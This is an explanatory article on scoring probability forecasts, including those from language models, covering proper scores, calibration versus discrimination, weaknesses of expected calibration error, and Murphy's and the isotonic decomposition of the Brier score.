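# Splitting a language model's forecast score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

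## What makes a probability forecast good?

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is, issued before the outcome is known. Weather services have published such forecasts for decades. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce them too, such as the probability that a bill passes by March or that the model's own answer to a trivia question is right. An evaluator collects many forecasts, waits for the results and averages a penalty for the distance between each probability and what happened. A high average penalty can come from probabilities that are systematically off, a failure to tell likely events from unlikely ones, or hard questions. Statisticians can split the average into parts that match these causes, using concepts that mostly come from weather forecasting.

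The *outcome* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The *base rate* is the share of cases in the evaluation set in which the event occurred. If it rained on 3 of 10 days, the base rate of rain is 0.3.

A simple count of correct yes/no calls ignores how confident each forecast was. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) points out that probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 give the same yes/no call, even though they express very different confidence.

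### Calibration and discrimination

Take 100 yes/no questions, of which 40 turn out yes. Half of them look promising, and 30 of those 50 come out yes. The other 50 look unpromising, and 10 of them come out yes. Three forecasters answer all 100:

- The base-rate forecaster states 0.40 every time.
- The exaggerating forecaster states 0.95 for the promising questions and 0.05 for the unpromising ones.
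- The informative forecaster states 0.60 and 0.20.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) gives the usual example that, among all cases with a stated probability of about 0.80, the event should have occurred about 80% of the time. The informative forecaster is calibrated. The base-rate forecaster knows nothing about any single question but is also calibrated, because exactly 40 of the 100 cases marked 0.40 came out yes. The exaggerating forecaster is not, because events marked 0.95 happened 60% of the time and events marked 0.05 happened 20% of the time.

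*Discrimination* is the degree to which the forecasts separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. The base-rate forecaster has none. The exaggerating and informative forecasters have the same amount because they rank the questions identically. The standard way to display discrimination is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of events above a probability threshold against the share of non-events above it, for every threshold. With a threshold between their two probabilities, the exaggerating and informative forecasters both catch 30 of the 40 events and raise false alarms on 20 of the 60 non-events. Changing the probabilities without changing their order does not affect the curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for random guessing, and 0.71 for these two forecasters.

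Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, note that an order-preserving map can correct miscalibration after the fact but cannot create discrimination. Replacing every 0.95 with 0.60 and every 0.05 with 0.20 turns the exaggerating forecaster into the informative one. No such replacement helps the base-rate forecaster, who would still give every case the same probability.

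Real forecasters also exaggerate their confidence. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts for the US Weather Bureau, and rain fell on only about half the occasions when the stated probability was 0.80 or more. Brier also warned that good agreement between stated and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set the goal of making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated. They add that forecasts of the long-run average are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness.

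### Scores that make honesty pay

A single number that captures both qualities must also give forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. The linear score, which penalizes a forecast by the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, fails this condition. If a forecaster thinks an event has probability 0.6, stating 0.6 brings an expected penalty of 0.48, while stating 1 brings only 0.40, so the forecaster does better by pretending to be certain. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) discuss this practice of stating anything other than one's true belief, which they call hedging.

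A *proper score* removes the incentive. Write $S(p,y)$ for the penalty when the forecaster states $p$ and the outcome is $y$. The score is proper if, for an event $Y$ with true probability $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}[S(q,Y)] \le \mathbb{E}[S(p,Y)] \quad \text{for every } p,$$

and *strictly proper* if only $p=q$ achieves the minimum. (Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise, so their inequality points the other way.) The share of wrong yes/no calls is proper but not strictly proper. At a true probability of 0.6, every statement above one half carries the same expected error of 0.4, so honesty costs nothing and gains nothing.

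The best-known strictly proper score is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) contains the short piece of algebra that shows why it works. With probability $q$ the event occurs and the penalty is $(p-1)^2$; otherwise the penalty is $p^2$. The expected penalty is therefore

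$$\begin{aligned} q(p-1)^2+(1-q)p^2 &= p^2-2pq+q \\ &= (p-q)^2+q(1-q). \end{aligned}$$

The forecaster controls only $(p-q)^2$, which is zero when $p=q$. The remainder, $q(1-q)$, comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so it is there even when the forecaster knows $q$ exactly. It is largest at $q=0.5$, where it equals 0.25, and is zero when $q$ is 0 or 1.

In Brier's own example, rain fell on 3 of 10 occasions. A constant forecast of 0.3 scored 0.42, and a constant forecast of 0.2 scored 0.44. Brier summed the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores are twice today's values of 0.21 and 0.22. The first value is the uncertainty, $0.3\times0.7$, and the second adds a miscalibration of $(0.2-0.3)^2=0.01$.

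By the same formula, a constant forecast of the base rate $\bar y$ always scores $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, and a raw Brier score means little without that baseline. Li and colleagues tested four Claude models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved from mid-2025 onwards. The models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, well below the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. But forecasting the base rate on every question would have scored about 0.216, so the models improved on that baseline by only about 0.03.

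The other common choice is the *logarithmic score*,

$$\text{LogS}(p,y) = -y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p),$$

which is also strictly proper and which Gneiting and Raftery trace back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. If an event occurs after a forecast of 0.01, the Brier penalty is 0.980 and the logarithmic penalty (in natural logarithms) is 4.6. After a forecast of 0.001 the Brier penalty has barely moved, to 0.998, and the logarithmic one has climbed to 6.9. After a forecast of 0 it is infinite.

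Strict propriety alone does not settle which score to use, because the Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper and can still rank forecasters differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares solar-flare forecasts from several agencies. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts beat those of Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193, but had an infinite mean logarithmic score, which a single flare that the forecast had ruled out is enough to cause. The economist Reinhard Selten, quoted in the paper, found it unacceptable to treat such a slip as "an unforgivable sin". Others may want that severity where a missed event is a catastrophe.

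For the three forecasters above, the scores come out as follows.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Wrong yes/no calls | Linear score | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0.40 | 40 | 0.48 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| Exaggerating | 0.95 or 0.05 | 30 | 0.32 | 0.273 | 0.935 |
| Informative | 0.60 or 0.20 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.587 |

The improper linear score ranks the exaggerating forecaster first. Both strictly proper scores rank the same forecaster last, behind one who ignores the questions, even though the exaggerating forecaster sorts the questions as well as the forecaster they rank first. A reader cannot tell from the Brier score of 0.273 that a simple relabelling of the forecasts would lower it to 0.200. Decomposing a score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty separates the part that relabelling can remove from the rest.

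### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Evaluators inspect calibration by itself with a *reliability diagram*, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. The exaggerating forecaster has one point far below the diagonal on the right (0.95 stated, 0.60 observed) and one above it on the left (0.05 stated, 0.20 observed), a pattern typical of overconfidence.

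Most models state many different values, each only a few times, so evaluators usually group the forecasts into bins and plot one point per bin. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the picture into one number, the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency across the bins:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\bigr| .$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average stated probability, and $\bar y_b$ is the share of them whose event occurred. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used this measure with equal-width bins to show that the image and text classifiers of the time were badly overconfident.

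*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a probability of 0.9 or more on 20 of the questions. Those forecasts averaged 0.946, but the event occurred in 14 of the 20 cases, or 0.70. The gap of 0.246 is weighted by the bin's share of the forecasts, 20/300, so this bin adds about 0.016 to the expected calibration error (ECE). Adding up the contributions from all ten bins gives an ECE of 0.120.

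In the three-forecaster example, the exaggerating forecaster has an ECE of 0.25 and the other two both have an ECE of 0. ECE does not measure discrimination, so Alves and Vermeersch include a base-rate constant, which has a perfect ECE but no discrimination, in their comparison of confidence methods.

### Two things a model can be confident about

So far, the outcome being forecast has been something in the world. A language model can also assign a probability to its own output, and the two cases need separate names.

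An *event forecast* is a model's probability for an outcome that does not depend on the model, such as an election result. Models that forecast the same events share the same outcomes and base rate. *Answer confidence* is a model's probability that its own answer is correct. The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the base rate is the model's own accuracy. Two models that answer the same questions can therefore have different outcomes and base rates. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of two models that assign probability 1 to every answer. The more accurate model gets the better ECE and Brier score, even though both are equally confident.

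On a yes/no question, it is easy to confuse the probability of the event with confidence in the answer. A model that answers "no" with 80% confidence has given the event a probability of 0.20, not 0.80. This confusion seems to have affected Nel's benchmark. The prompt asked for a yes or no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer is "yes". GPT-5.2-XHigh answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, but it reported a confidence below 50% only once. It was most likely reporting confidence in whichever answer it had just given. Nel scored the numbers as event forecasts, obtained an ECE of 0.395, the worst of the five models, and concluded that extended reasoning harms calibration. Read as confidence in the answer, the same numbers average 80%, and the answers were right 65% of the time, so the model would still be overconfident, but by about 15 points overall rather than 40.

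DeepSeek-V3.2 shows a similar mismatch, with 204 "no" answers but only 42 probabilities below one half. Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 show smaller mismatches. Only Claude Opus 4.5's probabilities roughly fit its answers, with 191 "no" answers and 177 probabilities below one half. Much of its lead in that comparison may come from having reported the quantity that the prompt requested.

### Where the number comes from

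There are three common ways to get a probability out of a language model.

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. An evaluator can read off the probability of the answer's tokens, often as a geometric mean so that long answers are not penalised for their length. This measures the probability of a particular wording. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that this is the wrong quantity for events. If a model is asked to predict the toss of a coin that favours heads, the most accurate policy is to answer "heads" every time, so the token probability of "heads" should approach 1 however slight the bias. Some of the probability may also go to other phrasings, such as "the coin landed on heads".

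The evaluator can ask the model to state a percentage, either with its answer or in a separate query about a proposed answer. Wagner and Abend favour this approach because these percentages refer to the event rather than to a string of words. The percentages can be coarse, though. The small model that Alves and Vermeersch studied used only 8 distinct values when scoring 10,705 of its own answers.

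An evaluator can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and taking the share of samples that give the most common answer. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 6 out of 10 samples agreeing, for a confidence of 0.6. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes several times as much computation as a single answer, and the evaluator has to decide when two answers count as the same.

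Researchers disagree on which of these is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that favours stated percentages over probabilities estimated by sampling, another that favours token probabilities for less common questions, and a third in which agreement among samples beats stated percentages. It also shows that whether stated or token confidence comes out better can depend on how the two are compared, even when the answers stay the same.

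## What does expected calibration error leave out?

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the calibration measure that machine-learning researchers report most often. Critics object that it ignores discrimination, depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins, is biased in small samples and can reward a forecaster for withholding information. Fixing one of these faults often leaves the others in place.

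### A perfect result for a constant forecast

The base-rate forecaster of the previous section had an ECE of zero. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example. One of 100 cardinals in a conclave will become pope, and a forecaster who gives each of them a probability of 0.01 has an ECE of zero. A better-informed forecaster gives 0.10 to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.005 to each of the other 95. The frequency of winning is 0.20 among the front-runners and zero among the rest, so this forecaster's ECE is about 0.01. The better-informed forecaster still does better on both the Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099) and the logarithmic score (0.032 against 0.056), where lower is better. With only one winner, the frequency among the five front-runners can only be 0 or 0.20, so ECE would be above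 zero even if 0.10 were the correct probability for each of them.

The same loophole lets a worthless recalibration method look excellent. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, used 10,000 images to estimate a pretrained image classifier's accuracy. On another 40,000 images, they kept its answers but replaced its confidence in each one with that estimate. For comparison, they applied temperature scaling, a standard method that softens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by one fitted constant.

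| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.851 | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.851 | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Same constant for every answer | 0.851 | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

A reader who saw only accuracy and ECE would pick the constant, even though it gives no information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Both proper scores are worse for the constant. The jump in the logarithmic score is partly due to the setup, because the constant leaves 0.15 to be split equally among 999 other classes, so the true class gets almost no probability whenever the model is wrong. Chidambaram and Ge name several influential papers that report only accuracy and ECE or its variants, including two early studies of language models that answer questions. They do not dispute those papers' findings, but they want a proper score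 reported alongside every calibration error.

A model that is right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence in every answer, right or wrong, has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero without any attempt to game the metric. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that ECE can be deceptively low when accuracy is high and confidence is uniform.

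### The choice of bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, from July to September 2016. The diagrams differed drastically depending on whether they used 9, 10 or 11 equal-width bins. The 10-bin diagram has a sharp upward spike at a probability of about 0.25 that looks like a serious calibration failure. But its bins hold fewer than nine forecasts each on average, so a small shift of the edges can move a few days into the next bin and change the observed frequency of rain in both.

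Even in large samples, ECE can depend on the number of bins when a language model states only a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that ECE for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. Most of the model's stated confidences were values such as 90, 95 and 100, so the result depended on which side of a bin edge those values fell.

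A relative change of 13% turns an ECE of 0.10 into 0.113, which matters only when the ECEs being compared are close. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared calibration across languages using different numbers of bins, and the models were much worse calibrated outside English whichever number was used. With 10 or more bins, LLaMA-3's ECE for the other languages stayed between 0.228 and 0.233.

Binning can also hide errors, because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel. Suppose the bin from 0.5 to 0.6 contains 100 forecasts of 0.52, of which 42 come true, and 100 forecasts of 0.58, of which 68 come true. Both groups are off by 0.10, but in opposite directions, so the average forecast and the overall frequency are both 0.55 and the bin adds nothing to ECE. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that for any set of bins and a model with continuous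 probabilities, some distribution of outcomes gives a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. When they tested an image classifier, 15 bins suggested a calibration error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

### Bias in small samples

Finer bins reduce the cancellation between forecasts that are too high and too low, but each bin contains fewer forecasts. The frequency in a small bin rarely matches the stated probability, even when that probability is right. ECE counts every gap as positive, so these chance gaps add up across bins.

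The size of the effect is easy to work out for the squared version of ECE, which averages the squared gaps. If a bin contains $n_b$ calibrated forecasts near $p$, its frequency has a variance of about $p(1-p)/n_b$. The bin's weight is $n_b/n$, so it contributes about $p(1-p)/n$ whatever its size. For forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, $p(1-p)$ averages 1/6, and $K$ equal-width bins together give

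$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{b=1}^{K}\frac{n_b}{n}(\bar y_b-\bar p_b)^2\right]\approx\frac{K}{6n}.$$

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) derives the exact expression, which differs from the formula only by a correction for empty bins. With 300 questions and ten bins, as in Nel's forecasting benchmark, the formula gives a perfectly calibrated forecaster a mean squared gap of 0.0056, or a root-mean-square gap of 0.075. A similar calculation gives an ordinary ECE of roughly 0.06 for the same forecaster. Claude Opus 4.5's ECE of 0.120 on that benchmark is well above this level, but an ECE of 0.06 would not have been evidence of miscalibration.

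Chance affects ECE less when a model is badly calibrated. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a language model's average ECE on random subsets drawn from 771 test sentences fell only from 0.263 with 50 sentences to 0.240 with 500, while the standard deviation across subsets fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The larger subsets overlapped heavily, so 0.008 understates how much ECE would vary across fresh samples.

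Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, also found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models and can lead evaluators to choose the wrong recalibration method. They compared which of three methods each measure would select for ten image classifiers. Binned ECE selected the same method as their best estimate of the true calibration error for three classifiers, and their alternative, ECE-sweep, did so for seven. ECE-sweep puts equal numbers of forecasts in each bin and adds bins as long as the observed frequencies keep rising with confidence.

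No estimator can remove the problem without assumptions. Chatterjee and Barber prove that if a model's probabilities fill some interval around one half, then for every estimator there is a distribution of outcomes for which its average estimate of the squared calibration error is off by at least 0.125, however much data it uses. An evaluator therefore has to assume something about how observed frequencies vary with stated probabilities, for example that they vary smoothly or, as in isotonic regression, that they never decrease as the stated probability rises.

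### An incentive to say less

ECE is not a proper score. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that a forecaster can never do worse on ECE by abandoning its individual forecasts and stating their average $\bar p$ every time. For binned ECE, this follows from the triangle inequality:

$$\text{ECE}=\frac1n\sum_b\Bigl|\sum_{i\in b}(y_i-p_i)\Bigr|\;\ge\;\frac1n\Bigl|\sum_{i}(y_i-p_i)\Bigr|=|\bar y-\bar p| .$$

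The right-hand side is the ECE of the constant forecast. The inequality holds for every possible set of outcomes, so switching to the constant forecast cannot raise the ECE, and the forecaster can switch without knowing the base rate. If the better-informed forecaster in the conclave example switched, the ECE would fall from about 0.01 to 0.0003, but the Brier score would rise from 0.0085 to 0.0099.

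*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes how forecasters who see results as they go can also use later, predictable events to offset earlier bad luck. For example, if a forecaster has stated 0.5 for 100 coin tosses and 45 came up heads, stating 0.5 for ten events that are certain to happen brings the record to 55 out of 110, and the bin looks perfectly calibrated. These incentives matter most when developers train or select models on ECE. When a model hasn't been tuned this way, the danger is that ECE may rank it misleadingly against other models.

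### What ECE gets right

ECE estimates how far off users will be, on average, if they take a model's stated confidence at face value. Many users have to, because someone who reads "80% sure" in a chatbot's answer has no recalibration map to correct that figure. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) describes a calibrated forecast as one that can be taken at face value. ECE is also easy to explain. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) interprets the average absolute gap as the probability mass by which the model is wrong. An ECE of 0.12 therefore means an average gap of 12 percentage points, whereas a Brier score of 0.273 has no such direct interpretation.

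ECE can reveal miscalibration that is hard to see in the Brier score. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, LLaMA-3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, at 0.419, but its Brier score of 0.196 was the second best outside English. An ECE of 0.419 means that miscalibration contributes at least $0.419^2$, or 0.176, to the Brier score, which is about nine-tenths of the total. The score was still low because the model was wrong so consistently that there was little uncertainty about the outcomes.

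Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, accept that ECE is biased, depends on the bins and rewards a constant forecast, but they still want a calibration score beside every benchmark result. They checked the technical reports or model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results, so even a flawed measure would be an improvement. A high ECE in a reasonably large sample is real evidence of bad probabilities, as *JUCAL* (2026) also notes, though a low one may mean very little.

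The miscalibration component of the isotonic decomposition (MCB) is a difference between two mean scores, so it is not on the probability scale. Under the Brier score, taking its square root converts it to that scale. Recalibrating the exaggerating forecaster from the previous section lowers the Brier score from 0.2725 to 0.2000, so MCB is 0.0725 and its square root is 0.27. This is the root-mean-square gap between the stated and recalibrated probabilities, which is also how Kumar and colleagues define calibration error. It exceeds the ECE of 0.25 because squaring gives more weight to the larger of the two gaps.

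The square root of MCB equals the root-mean-square gap when each recalibrated group contains a single stated value, but it can be somewhat larger when isotonic regression pools different values. Taking the square root also magnifies small errors when MCB is near zero, since an MCB of 0.001 becomes about 0.03. Under the logarithmic score, the square root of MCB can't be read as a root-mean-square gap.

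### Repairs that keep a single number

**Debiased errors** subtract the gap that chance alone would produce. For the squared version, the evaluator subtracts $\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)/(n_b-1)$ from the squared gap in each bin. In Claude Opus 4.5's top bin in Nel's benchmark, this lowers the gap only from 0.246 to 0.22, so little of it is due to chance. The corrected total can be slightly negative for a well-calibrated model. Berta and colleagues instead fit a recalibration map on part of the data and measure how much it improves forecasts on the rest, so that overfitting lowers the estimate instead of raising it. They tested this on 176 classifiers of tabular data with known calibration errors. Most estimators that used the same data for both steps overestimated the absolute error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the versions with separate data. Both approaches reduce the upward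 bias, and the second doesn't need bins, but a model that always forecasts the base rate still gets a near-perfect result.

**Kernel-smoothed errors** replace the bins with a weighted average of nearby outcomes, in which the weight shrinks with distance from the stated probability. This removes the bin edges, but the evaluator now needs a rule for the neighbourhood's width. SmoothECE, by Błasiok and Nakkiran, sets the width automatically. RankECE, by Chatterjee and Barber, doesn't need a width. It sorts the forecasts, multiplies each forecast's error, $y-p$, by its neighbour's, and averages the products. The products average out to zero for a calibrated model, while neighbours that are off in the same direction raise the average. Smoothing doesn't make the error measure discrimination. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, the constant confidence had a SmoothECE of 0.002, the same as its ordinary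 ECE.

**Distance-based errors** measure the smallest average change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. They avoid ECE's sudden jumps. Suppose a forecaster states 0.50 for events of which half occur, then moves to 0.51 for those that will occur and 0.49 for those that will not. With a bin edge at 0.50, ECE rises from 0 to 0.49, although the forecasts have become more informative. The distance from calibration is at most 0.01, because moving every forecast back by that amount restores calibration. But Hartline and colleagues prove that, as with ECE, a forecaster can never worsen its result on this measure by stating its average forecast every time.

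Their proposal removes that incentive. It splits the forecasts at a random threshold, adds up the errors on each side, squares the two sums and divides their total by $n^2$, then averages over all thresholds. Stating the true probabilities now minimises the expected result. However, the measure rewards informative forecasts only slightly. With 100 questions like those of the previous section, the expected value is 0.0020 for the informative forecaster and 0.0024 for the base-rate forecaster, and the difference shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows. This follows from Hartline and colleagues' requirement that a calibration measure approach zero in large samples for every calibrated forecaster, including the base-rate forecaster. An evaluator who cares about discrimination therefore needs a second number to measure it.

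## How does the isotonic decomposition work?

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits exactly into terms for reliability, resolution and uncertainty. His formula works well for forecasters who use a few round probabilities, but it fails when every forecast is different. The isotonic decomposition keeps the three components and changes how the evaluator recalibrates the forecasts.

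### Murphy's formula

Suppose a forecaster uses only $K$ distinct probabilities. Let $z_k$ be one of them, $n_k$ the number of times the forecaster states it, and $f_k$ the share of those cases in which the event occurs. With $n$ forecasts in total and a base rate of $\bar y$, the *binned decomposition* is

$$\text{BS}=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k(z_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{REL}}-\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k(f_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{RES}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{UNC}} .$$

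Reliability (REL) is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution (RES) measures how far the observed frequencies spread around the base rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty (UNC) is the score from always forecasting the base rate.

The formula follows from averaging the penalty over groups of equal forecasts. Within a group, the mean penalty is $(z_k-f_k)^2+f_k(1-f_k)$, by the same algebra that shows that the Brier score is proper. The average of $(z_k-f_k)^2$ over the groups is REL. The average of $f_k(1-f_k)$ is the variance of the outcomes within groups, which is their total variance, UNC, minus the variance between groups, RES.

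For the three forecasters who answered the same 100 questions, the split looks like this:

| Forecaster | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Exaggerating | 0.0725 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.2725 |
| Informative | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The whole difference between the exaggerating and informative forecasters' scores is in REL.

### When every forecast is different

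Suppose a model makes ten forecasts of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, and the outcomes, in order, are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The Brier score is 0.1625. Five of the ten events occurred, so UNC is 0.25.

Each forecast forms a group of its own, so the group's observed frequency is the outcome, 0 or 1. REL is then the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, which is the Brier score, and RES is the variance of the outcomes, which is UNC. The formula gives $0.1625-0.25+0.25$, which is correct but uninformative. Prati and Johari (2026) point out in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that this happens whenever all the forecasts are distinct. A forecaster who drew ten different numbers at random would get the same perfect resolution.

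The usual remedy is to group nearby forecasts into bins and use each bin's average forecast as $z_k$. On the ten forecasts, equal-width bins give these results:

| Number of bins | REL | RES | REL − RES + UNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0900 | 0.1625 |
| 5 | 0.0200 | 0.1000 | 0.1700 |
| 10 | 0.1625 | 0.2500 | 0.1625 |

REL ranges from zero to the entire Brier score depending on the choice of bins, which has nothing to do with the forecaster. The components also don't add up to 0.1625 with one or five bins, and with two bins they add up to it only by coincidence.

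In 2008, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe explained the mismatch in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*. Early studies had grouped forecasts by the exact probability issued, which was practical because forecasters chose from a short list such as 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. Binning replaces each forecast with its bin's average, so the formula decomposes the score of those averages rather than the score of the original forecasts. In 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal, the three components added up to as much as 25% more than the true Brier score of 0.19 when there were few bins.

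Adding the variance of the forecasts within bins and subtracting twice their covariance with the outcomes restores the total. In the ten-forecast example with five bins, the variance adds 0.0025 and the covariance term subtracts 0.0100, which brings 0.1700 back to 0.1625.

Researchers disagree about where the leftover of −0.0075 belongs. Stephenson and colleagues include it in resolution, because a one-to-one relabelling of the forecasts cannot easily remove it. This raises RES from 0.1000 to 0.1075 and leaves REL at 0.0200. If the components are instead defined as differences between scores, the leftover goes into reliability, which lowers REL to 0.0125 and leaves RES at 0.1000.

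### Components as differences between scores

In 2017 Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, showed that Murphy's terms compare the mean scores of three sets of forecasts. Let $\bar S_X$ be the mean score of the forecasts as issued, $\bar S_C$ the mean score after recalibration, and $\bar S_R$ the mean score of a constant reference forecast. Then

$$\bar S_X=\text{MCB}-\text{DSC}+\text{UNC},$$

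where

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{UNC}&=\bar S_R,\\
\text{DSC}&=\bar S_R-\bar S_C,\\
\text{MCB}&=\bar S_X-\bar S_C.
\end{aligned}$$

Miscalibration (MCB) is how much recalibration would improve the forecaster's score. Discrimination (DSC) is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the reference forecast. If recalibration replaces each distinct probability with the observed frequency for that probability, and the reference is the base rate, then under the Brier score MCB, DSC and the uncertainty term equal Murphy's REL, RES and UNC, respectively.

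The identity holds for any score and any choice of recalibrated and reference forecasts, because $\bar S_C$ and $\bar S_R$ cancel, so it is no reason to prefer a particular choice. For example, recalibrating the ten forecasts with a single bin turns them all into 0.5 and gives an MCB of $0.1625-0.25=-0.0875$, which would mean the forecaster was better than calibrated. When recalibration makes the score worse, Siegert keeps the original forecasts, which sets MCB to zero.

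There is a deeper reason to expect three meaningful components. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score has such a split in expectation. Let $e(q)$ be the expected penalty for correctly stating a probability $q$, and let $d(p,q)$ be the extra penalty for stating $p$ when the truth is $q$. If $\pi$ is the true probability of the event given the stated forecast $p$, and $\bar\pi$ is its average, the expected score is

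$$\mathbb{E}[S(p,Y)]=\mathbb{E}[d(p,\pi)]-\mathbb{E}[d(\bar\pi,\pi)]+e(\bar\pi).$$

Under the Brier score, $d(p,q)=(p-q)^2$ and $e(q)=q(1-q)$. Under the logarithmic score, $e$ is the Shannon entropy and $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had published a similar result for yes/no events in the early 1980s, which Bröcker discovered only while preparing the manuscript. Bröcker also proved that if one forecaster could imitate another's forecasts by adding random noise to its own, the first has at least as much resolution as the second.

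In practice, the evaluator has to estimate $\pi$ from the outcomes, and the components depend on the estimation method. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), which defines "calibration loss" as the raw score minus the recalibrated score, warns of this dependence. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed the general split in 1986. He used the observed frequency at each distinct forecast as the estimate, but noted that these frequencies need smoothing when there are many distinct forecasts.

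Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, argue that the evaluator should not be free to choose how to recalibrate the forecasts or which reference to use. They recalibrate the forecasts by isotonic regression, computed with the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm, and use the base rate as the reference. Both are calibrated on the evaluation data, meaning that among all cases with the same value, the event occurs with exactly that frequency. The evaluator does not have to choose bins or any other setting. They call their approach CORP, for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based.

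The isotonic decomposition assumes that events do not become less frequent as the stated probability rises. Dimitriadis and colleagues find this assumption natural because practitioners already dismiss dips in a reliability diagram as artefacts. But if a dip is real, the decomposition underestimates both MCB and DSC.

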